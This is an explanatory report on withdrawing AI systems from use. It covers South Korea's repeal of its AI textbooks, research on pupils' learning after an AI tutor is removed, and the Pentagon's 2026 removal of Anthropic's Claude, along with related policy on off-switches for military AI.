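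The ministry hurried the AI textbooks into use in 18 months, when a printed textbook normally takes 33. Development took 12 months instead of 18, review took three instead of nine, and preparation for use took three instead of six. These figures come from Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the programme. Rest of World reports that she put them to the education minister in January 2025 and asked why he had rushed it.

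State auditors later reported that the ministry set the launch date for the AI textbooks after seven internal meetings, then held 22 discussions without seeking the views of pupils, parents or teachers, according to 세계일보's *감사원 “尹정부, 준비 없이 AI 교과서 도입*. It also skipped a pilot and invited publishers to submit textbooks for approval before it had written the technical standards. The head of the agency that trained the teachers admitted in January 2026 that the publishers had finished late, so teachers had practised on material that differed from the real textbooks (his apology is in 오마이뉴스's *'1조 4천 투입 AI교과서' 연수 총괄 교육정보원장, 뒤늦게 "반성한다*).

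Opposition grew before the launch. A teachers' union and civic groups sued the minister in November 2024, partly because the textbooks were compulsory. In January 2025 the ministry gave way on that point and made the first year a voluntary trial. The textbooks arrived in classrooms in March, and pupils and teachers soon complained of factual errors, extra work and technical faults. A pupil on Jeju Island told Rest of World that the faults had delayed all his classes, but a primary school teacher near Seoul said the textbooks saved him time and helped struggling pupils.

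Meanwhile, President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had championed the textbooks, lost office in April after trying to impose martial law. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, had promised during his campaign to rescind the policy. On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly passed a law that limits the definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books, and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology" (The Korea Herald's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*).

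The law withdrew the AI textbooks' status as textbooks but did not ban them. Schools may still use them as supplementary material, but the law removed the clear basis for public funding. Financial News' *AI Textbook, Ultimately Loses Textbook Status* (2025) warned that schools might have to pay subscription fees that education offices had previously covered. The share of schools using the textbooks then fell by about half, from 37 percent in the first semester to 19 percent in the second, according to figures that Kang compiled.

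### The lawsuits and what remained in 2026

Rest of World reports that public spending on the programme exceeded 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million), including equipment and teacher training. The auditors' figure for 2023 to 2025 is 1.41 trillion won. The publishers say they invested another 800 billion won.

More than ten publishers sued the state on 23 June 2026 for about 200 billion won in damages, according to Herald Business. They argue that they invested because they trusted government policy. They had also filed a constitutional complaint in November 2025, which may take at least two years. The plaintiffs had agreed to keep the damages suit quiet, reportedly because they still depend on the ministry and schools for business.

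Two other suits have already failed. On 23 July the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed a challenge by Chunjae Textbook and YBM to the decision that made the textbooks voluntary (세계일보, *'AI교과서 사업 축소' 교육부에 반발한 발행사들 소송…1심서 각하*). On 14 August it dismissed another by Chunjae over the official subscription fees (박, 2026, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*). This kind of dismissal means that a suit did not meet the legal requirements to be heard, so neither ruling settles whether the government treated the publishers fairly.

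Schools that want to keep an AI textbook now depend on companies with less reason to maintain it. One publisher, Woongjin Thinkbig, decided to leave the business, and Chunjae Textbook began a restructuring that may cost hundreds of jobs. Another, Visang, improved its product for the 2026 school year and estimates that it will be about 40 percent more stable, according to 홍 in *수업중 ‘끊김’ 잡았다… 비상교육, AIDT 40% 안정성 개선 승부수*.

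When a supplier leaves, a school can lose an AI program it was happy with, along with any pupil records stored only on the supplier's computers. A mathematics teacher who relied on the program to track 30 pupils would then have to use paper tests to find out again who can add fractions. This takes a week or two if the teacher has a suitable test, and is much easier if the school has exported the records every term.

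### Why South Korea could stop so soon

Hardly anyone depended on the AI textbooks, although they were official and expensive and schools in every part of the country had signed up for them. The auditors found that, in schools that had adopted them, only 8.1 percent of pupils used them on ten or more days between March and May 2025, on average across years and subjects. About 60 percent never logged in. In upper secondary English, 72.8 percent never did, as 오마이뉴스's *1조 4000억 '펑펑' 이주호 AI교과서, 학생 활용률은 8%* reports. If 8.1 percent is roughly right for the 37 percent of schools that took part, about 3 percent of the pupils in the intended years used an AI textbook regularly.

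Most teachers were not using the AI textbooks before the law changed. In July 2025 the auditors surveyed 513 mathematics and English teachers at these schools, and 85.5 percent had never used one or had stopped. The most common reason they gave was that the textbooks were little more than digital copies of the printed books and did not help much.

When the law passed, schools already had a working alternative to the AI textbooks. More than 60 percent had never adopted them and had taught the same subjects in the same months without them. In the schools that had adopted them, most pupils were already learning some other way. Neither the teachers nor the timetable had to change.

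The change of government explains less of the withdrawal than it seems to. The ministry made the textbooks voluntary in January, after Yoon's impeachment but months before the election, and that step probably did most to keep schools from becoming dependent on them. The National Assembly had also backed an earlier bill to reclassify the textbooks, but they still launched with official status. Lee's victory mattered mainly for the last step, because the new president wanted the textbooks to lose that status.

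Stopping also saved the cost of subscriptions, which the auditors reported would have been between 336 billion and 1.07 trillion won a year. A hospital that withdraws an AI system often spends more, because it has to hire people to do the work.

Withdrawing the AI textbooks would have been much harder in 2030 if the original plan had gone ahead. If every school had used them in most subjects for several years, publishers might have stopped making printed ones because nobody ordered them. By Kang's figures, new printed textbooks would take 33 months, almost twice as long as the AI textbooks took to introduce. Schools could reprint old editions much sooner, as long as the curriculum had not changed. But some teachers would never have planned a year's lessons without the software and would need training. South Korea's experience is therefore good evidence that a country can stop early, but little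 evidence of how it would cope if it discovered a mistake late.

It is unclear whether the textbooks were bad for learning. Without a pilot, the ministry had no sound comparison between pupils who used them and similar pupils who did not, and pupils used them too little in the first semester to provide much of a comparison. The complaints were a good reason to end compulsory use, but they could not show whether a better version would have helped the pupils it was meant for, such as those whose parents cannot afford private lessons.

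### When the software has given the grades

Switching off marking software raises a different problem from switching off a tutoring program, because marking affects where pupils go next rather than what they learn. Suppose an exam board finds a fault in its marking software a week after publishing results for 400,000 essays. Re-marking the essays by hand at 15 minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or 20 hours for each of 5,000 teachers. If the board can find the teachers, they could finish in two or three weeks, but some universities may have filled their courses by then.

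The board could act within days if it already had another grade for every pupil, such as one that teachers had submitted before the exam. These grades would work as a fallback only if the teachers had decided on them without seeing the software's. Teachers' grades are also imperfect, since a teacher may be generous to a pupil she likes or mark more strictly than a teacher at another school. The board should therefore check which groups of pupils the change would disadvantage.

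Correcting grades doesn't add university places, so a pupil whose grades rise may take a place that someone else expected, as with the kidney waiting list. Universities have more flexibility than transplant surgeons, though, because they can teach a few extra students or hold a place until the following year. An exam board that wants to keep these options open should tell universities as soon as it suspects a fault, before it knows the correct grades.

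### What happens when pupils lose an AI tutor

An experiment in Turkey comes closest to testing what happens to pupils after AI is withdrawn. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave pupils at one large high school AI help in mathematics and then took it away (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). Almost 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

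The researchers divided the pupils into three groups. One practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, an ordinary chat program that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed simply to act as a mathematics tutor. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

In one study, pupils with AI did better while practising. After the researchers removed it, pupils who had used GPT Base got grades 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the study. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

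Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". A pupil who asks an unrestricted chatbot for help with $3x + 5 = 20$ gets $x = 5$ and can copy it down. A pupil with a guarded tutor might instead get a question about what to subtract from both sides. She still has to do the subtraction and division herself, and she will need those steps when the tutor is gone. She is also less likely to think she has understood something when she has only read the answer.

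This loss differs from the one researchers looked for in colonoscopy. Experienced doctors already had a skill, which they might lose through disuse and might recover with practice. The Turkish pupils were meeting much of the material for the first time, so many of them probably never acquired the skill and may need teaching as well as practice.

The experiment also suggests why a school might discover such a fault late. Marks for work done with the AI went up while the pupils learned less. A head teacher who looked only at those marks would conclude that the tutor was a success. If the school then switched it off, marks would drop, and parents might well blame the shutdown for learning lost over the previous years. A one-lesson test without AI every term would reveal the problem much sooner.

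Four sessions at one school are weak evidence of what years of use would do. The 17 percent gap could grow as later topics build on earlier ones, or shrink as pupils learn from bad test results that copying doesn't work.

Newer studies are more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with ordinary generative AI and some without. Those with AI did better in an unaided test straight afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. If the students chose how to use it, this difference may partly be because keen students were more likely to ask for explanations.

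The result conflicts with the Turkish one less than it first appears to. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, which probably helped them in a test on the topic. A pupil practising equations has no such use for the time she saves, because she learns by solving them. An AI that solves them for her removes most of the exercise.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, an AI model supervised by human tutors, with 165 pupils at British secondary schools. The trial randomly assigned pupils to either the supervised AI or a human tutor. Pupils with the supervised AI did at least as well on every outcome measured. The trial was small and exploratory, and it did not test withdrawing the AI. But its design would help a school that had to stop using the AI, because a trained tutor already follows each conversation.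 If the AI fails, that tutor can take over, though perhaps for fewer pupils at a time.

### The years that pupils cannot repeat

None of these studies followed a *cohort*, meaning all the pupils who start school in the same year, through years of AI teaching and out the other side. The arithmetic of cohorts makes late discovery especially costly in schools. If a school has $g$ year groups and uses a faulty program in all of them for $n$ years, the number of cohorts that have used it is

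$$g + n - 1,$$

and by the final year $n - 1$ of these have already left.

If a lower secondary school with three year groups finds a fault in its AI during the first year of use, the fault has affected three cohorts, all still enrolled. If the school doesn't find it until the fifth year, the fault has affected seven cohorts, and four have left. With 100 pupils in each cohort, the school can no longer teach 400 of the 700 affected pupils. In South Korea, the AI textbooks had official status for only one semester, and none of the year groups that started with them was about to leave, so nearly every pupil who used them would be back at school the next year.

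The pupils who remain do not all have the same chance of catching up. Suppose the faulty program set each pupil back the equivalent of 20 lessons a year, and the school withdraws it at the end of its fifth year of use. The school then offers one extra lesson a week in a school year of 38 weeks. The youngest cohort is 20 lessons behind and can catch up by about the middle of the next year. The middle cohort is 40 lessons behind and will make up 38 of them before leaving. The oldest cohort is 60 lessons behind and leaves before the extra lessons begin.

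It may therefore make sense for the school to help the oldest pupils first, for example with a summer course, even though younger pupils would benefit from extra teaching for longer. Pupils can also repeat a year, but then they lose a year because of the school's mistake. The school authority could offer former pupils free evening classes or another chance to take an exam. It would need their addresses and a record of who used which version of the program. Even then, many would probably not come.

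Catching up also requires teachers. If the school used the software to manage with fewer mathematics teachers, it now needs enough for both the ordinary lessons and the extra ones.

### Chatbots that schools cannot switch off

Pupils bring their own AI to school, whereas a hospital that removes its triage software can be fairly sure that patients won't bring a replacement. In a 2025 survey by the Korea Press Foundation, 67.6 percent of South Korean teenagers said they had used AI in the past week, according to 권 (2026), in *[에듀플러스]초등생 절반이 챗GPT 쓰는데…AI 교육은 여전히 '실과 한 단원'*. The law on AI textbooks was not meant to change this and did not do so.

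A school that withdraws a guarded tutor may therefore send some of its pupils to an unguarded one. If the Turkish results hold more widely, those pupils could learn less than with either the official tutor or no AI. In the rule for stopping, a school's estimate of $w$, the harm without the AI, therefore has to include the harm from pupils' use of chatbots at home. Suppose that, compared with having no AI, a pupil loses one lesson's worth of learning a month with a faulty but guarded tutor and three with an unrestricted chatbot. If the school removes the tutor and half of the pupils switch to a chatbot while the rest use no AI, the average loss rises from 1 to 1.5 lessons a month.

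This is a reason to keep the faulty tutor only if the school can do nothing about the switching. The school could have pupils do more practice in class, where a teacher can see them, and count homework for less of the final mark. Both measures take up lesson time, but they are also useful while the tutor is running because they show teachers what pupils can do alone.

*고교생 12만 명에게 유료 AI, 무엇을 가르칠지는 정했습니까*, an article by a science teacher in 오마이뉴스, describes a South Korean government scheme to give about 120,000 high school pupils from poor families or rural areas paid access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The scheme runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and the government has not yet decided whether to continue it. The teacher worries that pupils who have got used to these services may then be unable to afford them. Better-off classmates could go on paying, so ending the scheme might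 bring back the gap it was meant to close.

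## The armed forces: removing an AI system during a war

A hospital that switches off an AI system can postpone operations, and a school can repeat a lesson, but armed forces at war can postpone only some of their own attacks and none of the enemy's. In 2026, while at war with Iran, the United States removed Anthropic's AI model Claude from its armed forces. The reason was a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms, not a fault in the model, but the case is probably the most detailed public record of how a military removes an AI system that its staff use every day.

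### What the Pentagon used Claude for

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model through the Pentagon's checks for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In summer 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million. Less than two weeks before the break between the company and the Pentagon, an official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

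A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports and look for patterns in them (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Analysts also used Claude with Maven, Palantir's command-and-control platform. They fed satellite images and drone footage that Maven had organised to Claude and other models, for example to identify possible targets, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of a BBC report of 5 October.

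Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons. Removing it would therefore not disable any weapons, but analysts would get through less material. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. He didn't say how much of this work depended on Claude.

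### Seven months of deadlines

On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and gave his department six months to stop using its products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. American forces used Claude in the attack, according to two sources cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

Hegseth at first told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The formal designation, which the Pentagon issued on 5 March, was narrower and barred them from using Anthropic's technology in military work but not in other projects, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says* reports.

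Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, sent the first detailed instructions in a memo dated 6 March. She allowed 180 days, which would have ended on 2 September. The instructions covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for critical activities where "no viable alternative exists". The unit also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

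Davies also warned that adversaries could exploit weaknesses, with potentially catastrophic risks to troops. That warning is consistent with using Claude for six more months if losing it overnight would have done more harm. But the Pentagon published no comparison of these risks, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone made one.

On 2 April Davies signed a second, almost identical memo, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) notes that the new memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors, telling them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

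By the date of that letter, 98 of the 180 days had passed. Some contractors had heard earlier, but one that first learned of the deadline in July had 54 days to find and remove everything, less time than the order had taken to reach it. A service that discovers a dangerous fault would need a much faster way to reach the people who can act on it.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with Anthropic, estimated that about 90 percent of the move was complete. On 5 October the Pentagon said that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after Hegseth's order and six days after the last deadline. The Pentagon was answering a question from the BBC, so its statement doesn't show which day the use ended.

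### The dispute in court

Anthropic had wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that existing rules already prohibited what the company was worried about. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said its one fundamental principle was that the military must be able to use technology for "all lawful purposes".

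Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, arguing that the government was punishing it for protected speech and that no federal law authorised the designation. The administration defended the designation as a national security measure. On 27 August, Judge Rita F. Lin in California sided with Anthropic against the broader federal restrictions that had resulted from the dispute, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude, while the California ruling remains in place. Anthropic can still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to review the case.

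Until the second ruling, everyone who worked on the removal had to consider that a judge might order the Pentagon to reverse it.

### What took the time

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing the model itself was "simple". Most of the work was in what people had built around it.

Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. The Air Force laboratory collected their answers through an online form. Software companies buy from one another, so a contractor may not know that a program it licenses sends text to Claude. A contractor that uses 40 programs, each with five suppliers, would have 200 suppliers to ask. If 95 percent of them gave a clear answer within the 23 days the laboratory allowed for reporting, the contractor would still not know whether the other ten use Claude.

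Palantir would have to replace the model in Maven and rebuild parts of the software, according to a source quoted in a Reuters report that Air Force Times carried in March. Palantir's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and *workflows* (series of automated tasks). A prompt that works well with one model can produce worse answers from another, so someone has to test each workflow again.

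Security officials then have to approve the new combination for classified networks. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in March that this could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. If the Pentagon's account is right, the whole removal took about seven months. The estimate may have been too high, or officials may have sped up the process. They also began arranging alternatives early. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies in May, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. It isn't public whether anyone shortened or skipped a check to meet the deadline.

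Staff also had to learn how the new models fail, and those who had built the most elaborate workflows around Claude had the most to relearn. Kahn worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Suppose the old model made 20 mistakes in every 1,000 summaries, and analysts who knew its habits caught 90 percent of them, so two got through. A new model makes ten, but the analysts catch only half of these at first, so five get through. The finished summaries therefore contain more errors until the analysts learn the new model's weaknesses.

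Some staff delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Others complied because, as one official put it, nobody wanted to end their career over this. Contractors had to choose between committing to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

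Waiting was a reasonable bet for each of these people. Relations later improved, and President Trump met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, twice in the week before the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude. Waiting would be dangerous if the system were being shut down because of a fault. The people who like a tool best use it most, so they would be the most exposed to the fault and might be the last to believe it existed.

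### Two accounts of when Claude left Maven

In September, Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources, who included former defence officials and contractors, said that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the week before its statement of 5 October, for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Several of them said that Claude was part of Maven. Kahn took the delay as a sign that such models "are not just plug and play".

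Both accounts could be partly true. The BBC report doesn't make clear whether the use in that last week was through Maven or another program. Palantir may have changed the main model in spring while some units kept older workflows. Michael's figure of 90 percent doesn't resolve this either, because he didn't explain what he was counting. If he counted programs, the remaining 10 percent could have included the ones analysts used most.

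Neither side is neutral, since Michael had to show that the department could manage without Anthropic and some of the BBC's sources may have thought the removal was a mistake. Nobody outside the Pentagon can check their accounts, because the systems are classified. If the Pentagon had been recalling a faulty model, Congress and the public would have found it just as hard to learn whether dangerous copies were still running.

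Michael also said that users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models may have improved in the six months between the two statements, and a fast model can still be inconsistent. Neither man cited a test, so there is no public evidence on whether analysts work better or worse than before.

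### What the Pentagon did not have to do

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models rather than giving up AI. It had models from several rival companies to choose from, and much of its software needed changing but not replacing. Reuters found one example of staff working without AI. An official said they were now doing some tasks by hand, such as searching large data sets with Microsoft Excel. No one has reported how much slower this was or how long it went on.

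The removal therefore does not show how long American forces would need to learn to work without this kind of AI. The answer would probably differ between attack and defence. Suppose analysts without AI could examine 200 potential targets a day instead of 1,000. Commanders planning an air campaign could strike fewer targets, which might prolong the war or spare people who would have been hit by mistake under the faster process. Troops who use AI to spot incoming drones could not reduce their workload in this way, because the enemy decides how many drones arrive.

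Nobody had to look for past mistakes either. If the Pentagon had removed Claude because it misread a certain type of building, someone would have had to review the targets it had helped identify. At 1,000 potential targets a day, one month of war produces 30,000. At an hour each, 100 analysts would need seven and a half weeks to review them, and would be unavailable for the current war during that time. Although the review could not undo a strike, it could correct the target lists and help the victims' families get an explanation.

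A discovered fault would also have made the timetable much harder to defend. Staff could keep using Claude for seven months because most of them thought it worked well. If it had been known to pick out wrong targets, commanders would have had to decide within days which uses to end immediately.

### How much depends on Maven

On 9 March, three days after Davies ordered Claude removed from the Pentagon's systems, Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent program. According to DefenseScoop, his order gave leaders until the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, one day after the deadline for removing Claude. The Pentagon was therefore becoming more dependent on another company's platform while it removed Claude.

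Maven has continued after losing a supplier before. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the project was only a year old then. By 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief.

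This figure is loose, and it comes from an official who wants people to adopt Maven. It is also unclear what "replaced" means. If the older systems still run somewhere and receive updates, units could return to them within weeks. If technicians have deleted them, or nobody has kept their maps and contact lists current, the Pentagon would have to rebuild them. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* names one of the older systems, the Command Post Computing Environment. Army instructors are developing a standard eight-hour Maven course for operators. Each year that soldiers take this course and no refresher in the older system, fewer of them will be able to return to it.

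Combining many systems into one doesn't necessarily make failures more common, but it does make them larger. Suppose a force has eight separate systems, each with a 5 percent chance a year of a fault that forces it off. The chance that at least one goes off in a given year is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34,$$

and the force loses 0.4 systems a year on average. If one platform does all eight jobs and has the same 5 percent risk, the average loss is still 0.4 jobs a year, but they all go at once. A headquarters can usually improvise one missing function with telephones and extra staff. It can't do that for eight in the same week. In return, a single platform spares analysts from copying data between programs, which causes mistakes of its own, so the Pentagon may well be right to prefer it. It would then need a more thorough fallback for Maven than it ever had for any of the older systems.

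Removing an AI system depends on staff habits as much as on software. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office, a rule meant to force them to learn a new skill. A team under this rule would stop producing unaided work, so its commander would no longer know how well it performs without AI.

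### NSPM-11: who holds the switch

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum doesn't mention Anthropic, but Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, sees no other explanation for it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

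Two of the memorandum's provisions bear on shutdowns. Agencies must bring in advanced models from several suppliers, and they must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, such as for critical missions. Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the memorandum left room for this. These exceptions have the same weakness as the waivers for civilian agencies.

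The case for both provisions is strong. Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any company can fall behind its rivals. If several models are ready to run, a fault in one need not stop the work unless the others share it. A company that can switch off a military system at will could also do so by accident or in a quarrel over money, or an intruder could do it through the company's computers. The Fable 5 shutdown, a week after Trump signed the memorandum, showed how fast a provider can cut customers off.

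The rule on changes may also help people find faults, since unannounced updates make mistakes harder to count. Under NSPM-11, the Pentagon would have to know about each material change, so it could test every version separately.

The objection is that the memorandum removes one way to stop a faulty system. A provider with many customers may be the first to see a fault. Suppose a company learns from its civilian customers that its model has confused ambulances with military lorries since a recent update. It could disable the model for a chain of insurance companies within an hour, but it would need approval to disable or repair it for the armed forces, because both are material changes. The memorandum doesn't name an official to decide such requests or set a time limit. If the fault adds one wrong target per 1,000 examined, and analysts examine 1,000 a day, each day of waiting adds one more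 wrong target.

The seriousness of this problem depends on the contracts that agencies write. The company can still warn the Pentagon immediately, and NSPM-11 requires that people be able to monitor systems and take corrective action, so the government must keep its own way to shut them down. An on-call officer who can approve a shutdown at any hour would remove most of the problem. On classified networks, the provider may also see little of what its model does and might rarely be the first to notice a mistake. The larger risk is that the company says nothing, because a firm that has watched the Pentagon expel a competitor may hesitate to report a doubt that could look like an attempt to restrict the military.

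Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, are broadly positive about the memorandum but less sure about what will follow from it. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, sees it as a way for the government to manage its dependence on technology it can't build itself. But it leaves open who decides what the military may lawfully do with AI, and he wants Congress to settle this. Michael Horowitz, who helped to write the Biden administration's policy, finds more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the promises of accountability. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, is harsher, saying in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

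Jessica Tillipman, a government contracts specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the policy will work only if agencies negotiate it into each contract. Older contracts may still let the provider switch the system off.

### Weapons that people must be able to turn off

Claude could suggest a target but not fire at it. For systems that can fire, the Pentagon's main policy is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, last updated in 2023. It requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. NSPM-11 ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published the new version, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

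The scope of the directive is also in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A drone that chooses and attacks targets by itself is easy to classify. Software that ranks 1,000 targets for an officer who approves each in a few seconds is harder, because the officer formally decides but may add very little. If officials treat this software as an office tool, the requirement to be able to deactivate a weapon may not apply to it, even though in practice it chose the targets.

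Pentagon doctrine on choosing targets is moving towards more autonomy. Bloomberg reviewed a revision that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes today's systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisages future systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

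New institutions are forming around such weapons. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army wants to speed up autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems so that units have them by fiscal year 2028. The command is still a proposal, but two months later its planners set near-term deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Once a command has its own general, budget and careers, ending the use of these weapons will be harder, for the same reasons that a permanent program protects Maven. However, a stop order would also have one clear recipient, which the removal of Claude lacked.

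An enemy will try to use a weapon's off switch, a problem that hospitals and schools don't face. A drone needs a radio link to receive an order to stop, and the enemy can jam the link. Engineers can program the drone to land when it loses contact, but then jamming brings down every drone in the area. If it carries on instead, nobody can stop it from attacking the wrong vehicles. A compromise is to make the drone land after a set time without contact, such as 20 minutes. It can then do harm for at most 20 minutes after losing contact, and the enemy has to jam it for that long to bring it down.

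### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The choices are hardest in air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which can detect and engage missiles largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three airmen aboard the two aircraft. Although the Patriot was not AI in today's sense, its crews faced the same question as a hospital with a faulty alarm and had much less time to answer it.

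Suppose a battery stops nine out of ten incoming missiles in automatic mode, and seven out of ten when a person has to approve each shot. Each missile that gets through kills three people on average. Automatic mode also has a 5 percent chance each week of shooting down a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. If $m$ missiles arrive in a week, requiring approval leads to an average of $0.2 \times 3 \times m = 0.6m$ more deaths from missiles and prevents $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$ deaths from friendly fire. With ten missiles a week, the battery's crew should clearly leave automatic mode on. They should turn it off once they expect fewer than one missile in six weeks.

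The right decision can therefore change from one week to the next even though the fault stays the same. A commander who accepted the risk in the first days of an invasion should reconsider it when the enemy has few missiles left. This is easy to forget because nothing in the battery has changed and the crew is used to the setting.

The crew might also use automatic mode only against missiles and require approval before firing at anything that could be an aircraft. This fails if the fault is in how the system tells the two apart, as it was when the system classified the Tornado as a missile. Keeping aircraft out of the battery's range would protect them however the software classified them, but it would also keep them from supporting the troops there.

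### Standing down while the enemy does not

Armed forces have one more reason to keep using a faulty system, which is that the other side may keep using its own. The revised targeting doctrine states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If this reasoning justifies adopting such systems, it will also seem to justify keeping them running.

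The argument can be sound because, in a war, $w$ in the rule for stopping (the harm from working without the AI) depends on what the enemy does. In this example, two countries are at war, and both use AI that sometimes attacks the wrong targets, including their own troops. The table shows invented figures for one country's monthly losses, and the other country faces the same figures.

| | Enemy keeps its AI | Enemy stops using its AI |
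|---|---|---|
| Country keeps its AI | 12 | 10 |
| Country stops using its AI | 20 | 8 |

If both countries stop, each loses 8 a month instead of 12. Neither will stop first, because a country that stops alone loses 20. But once both have stopped, neither gains by starting again, since its losses would rise from 8 to 10. An agreement could hold as long as each side believed the other was keeping to it.

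The outlook is worse if a country loses only 5 when it alone keeps its AI. Each side would then do best by promising to stop and secretly continuing to use its AI, so they would need inspections. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, but they can't see from outside whether software is running, and a country can switch it back on within minutes. Countries at war would be unlikely to let the enemy's inspectors into their headquarters.

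The removal of Claude doesn't test any of this, because American forces never had to fight without AI against an enemy that used it.

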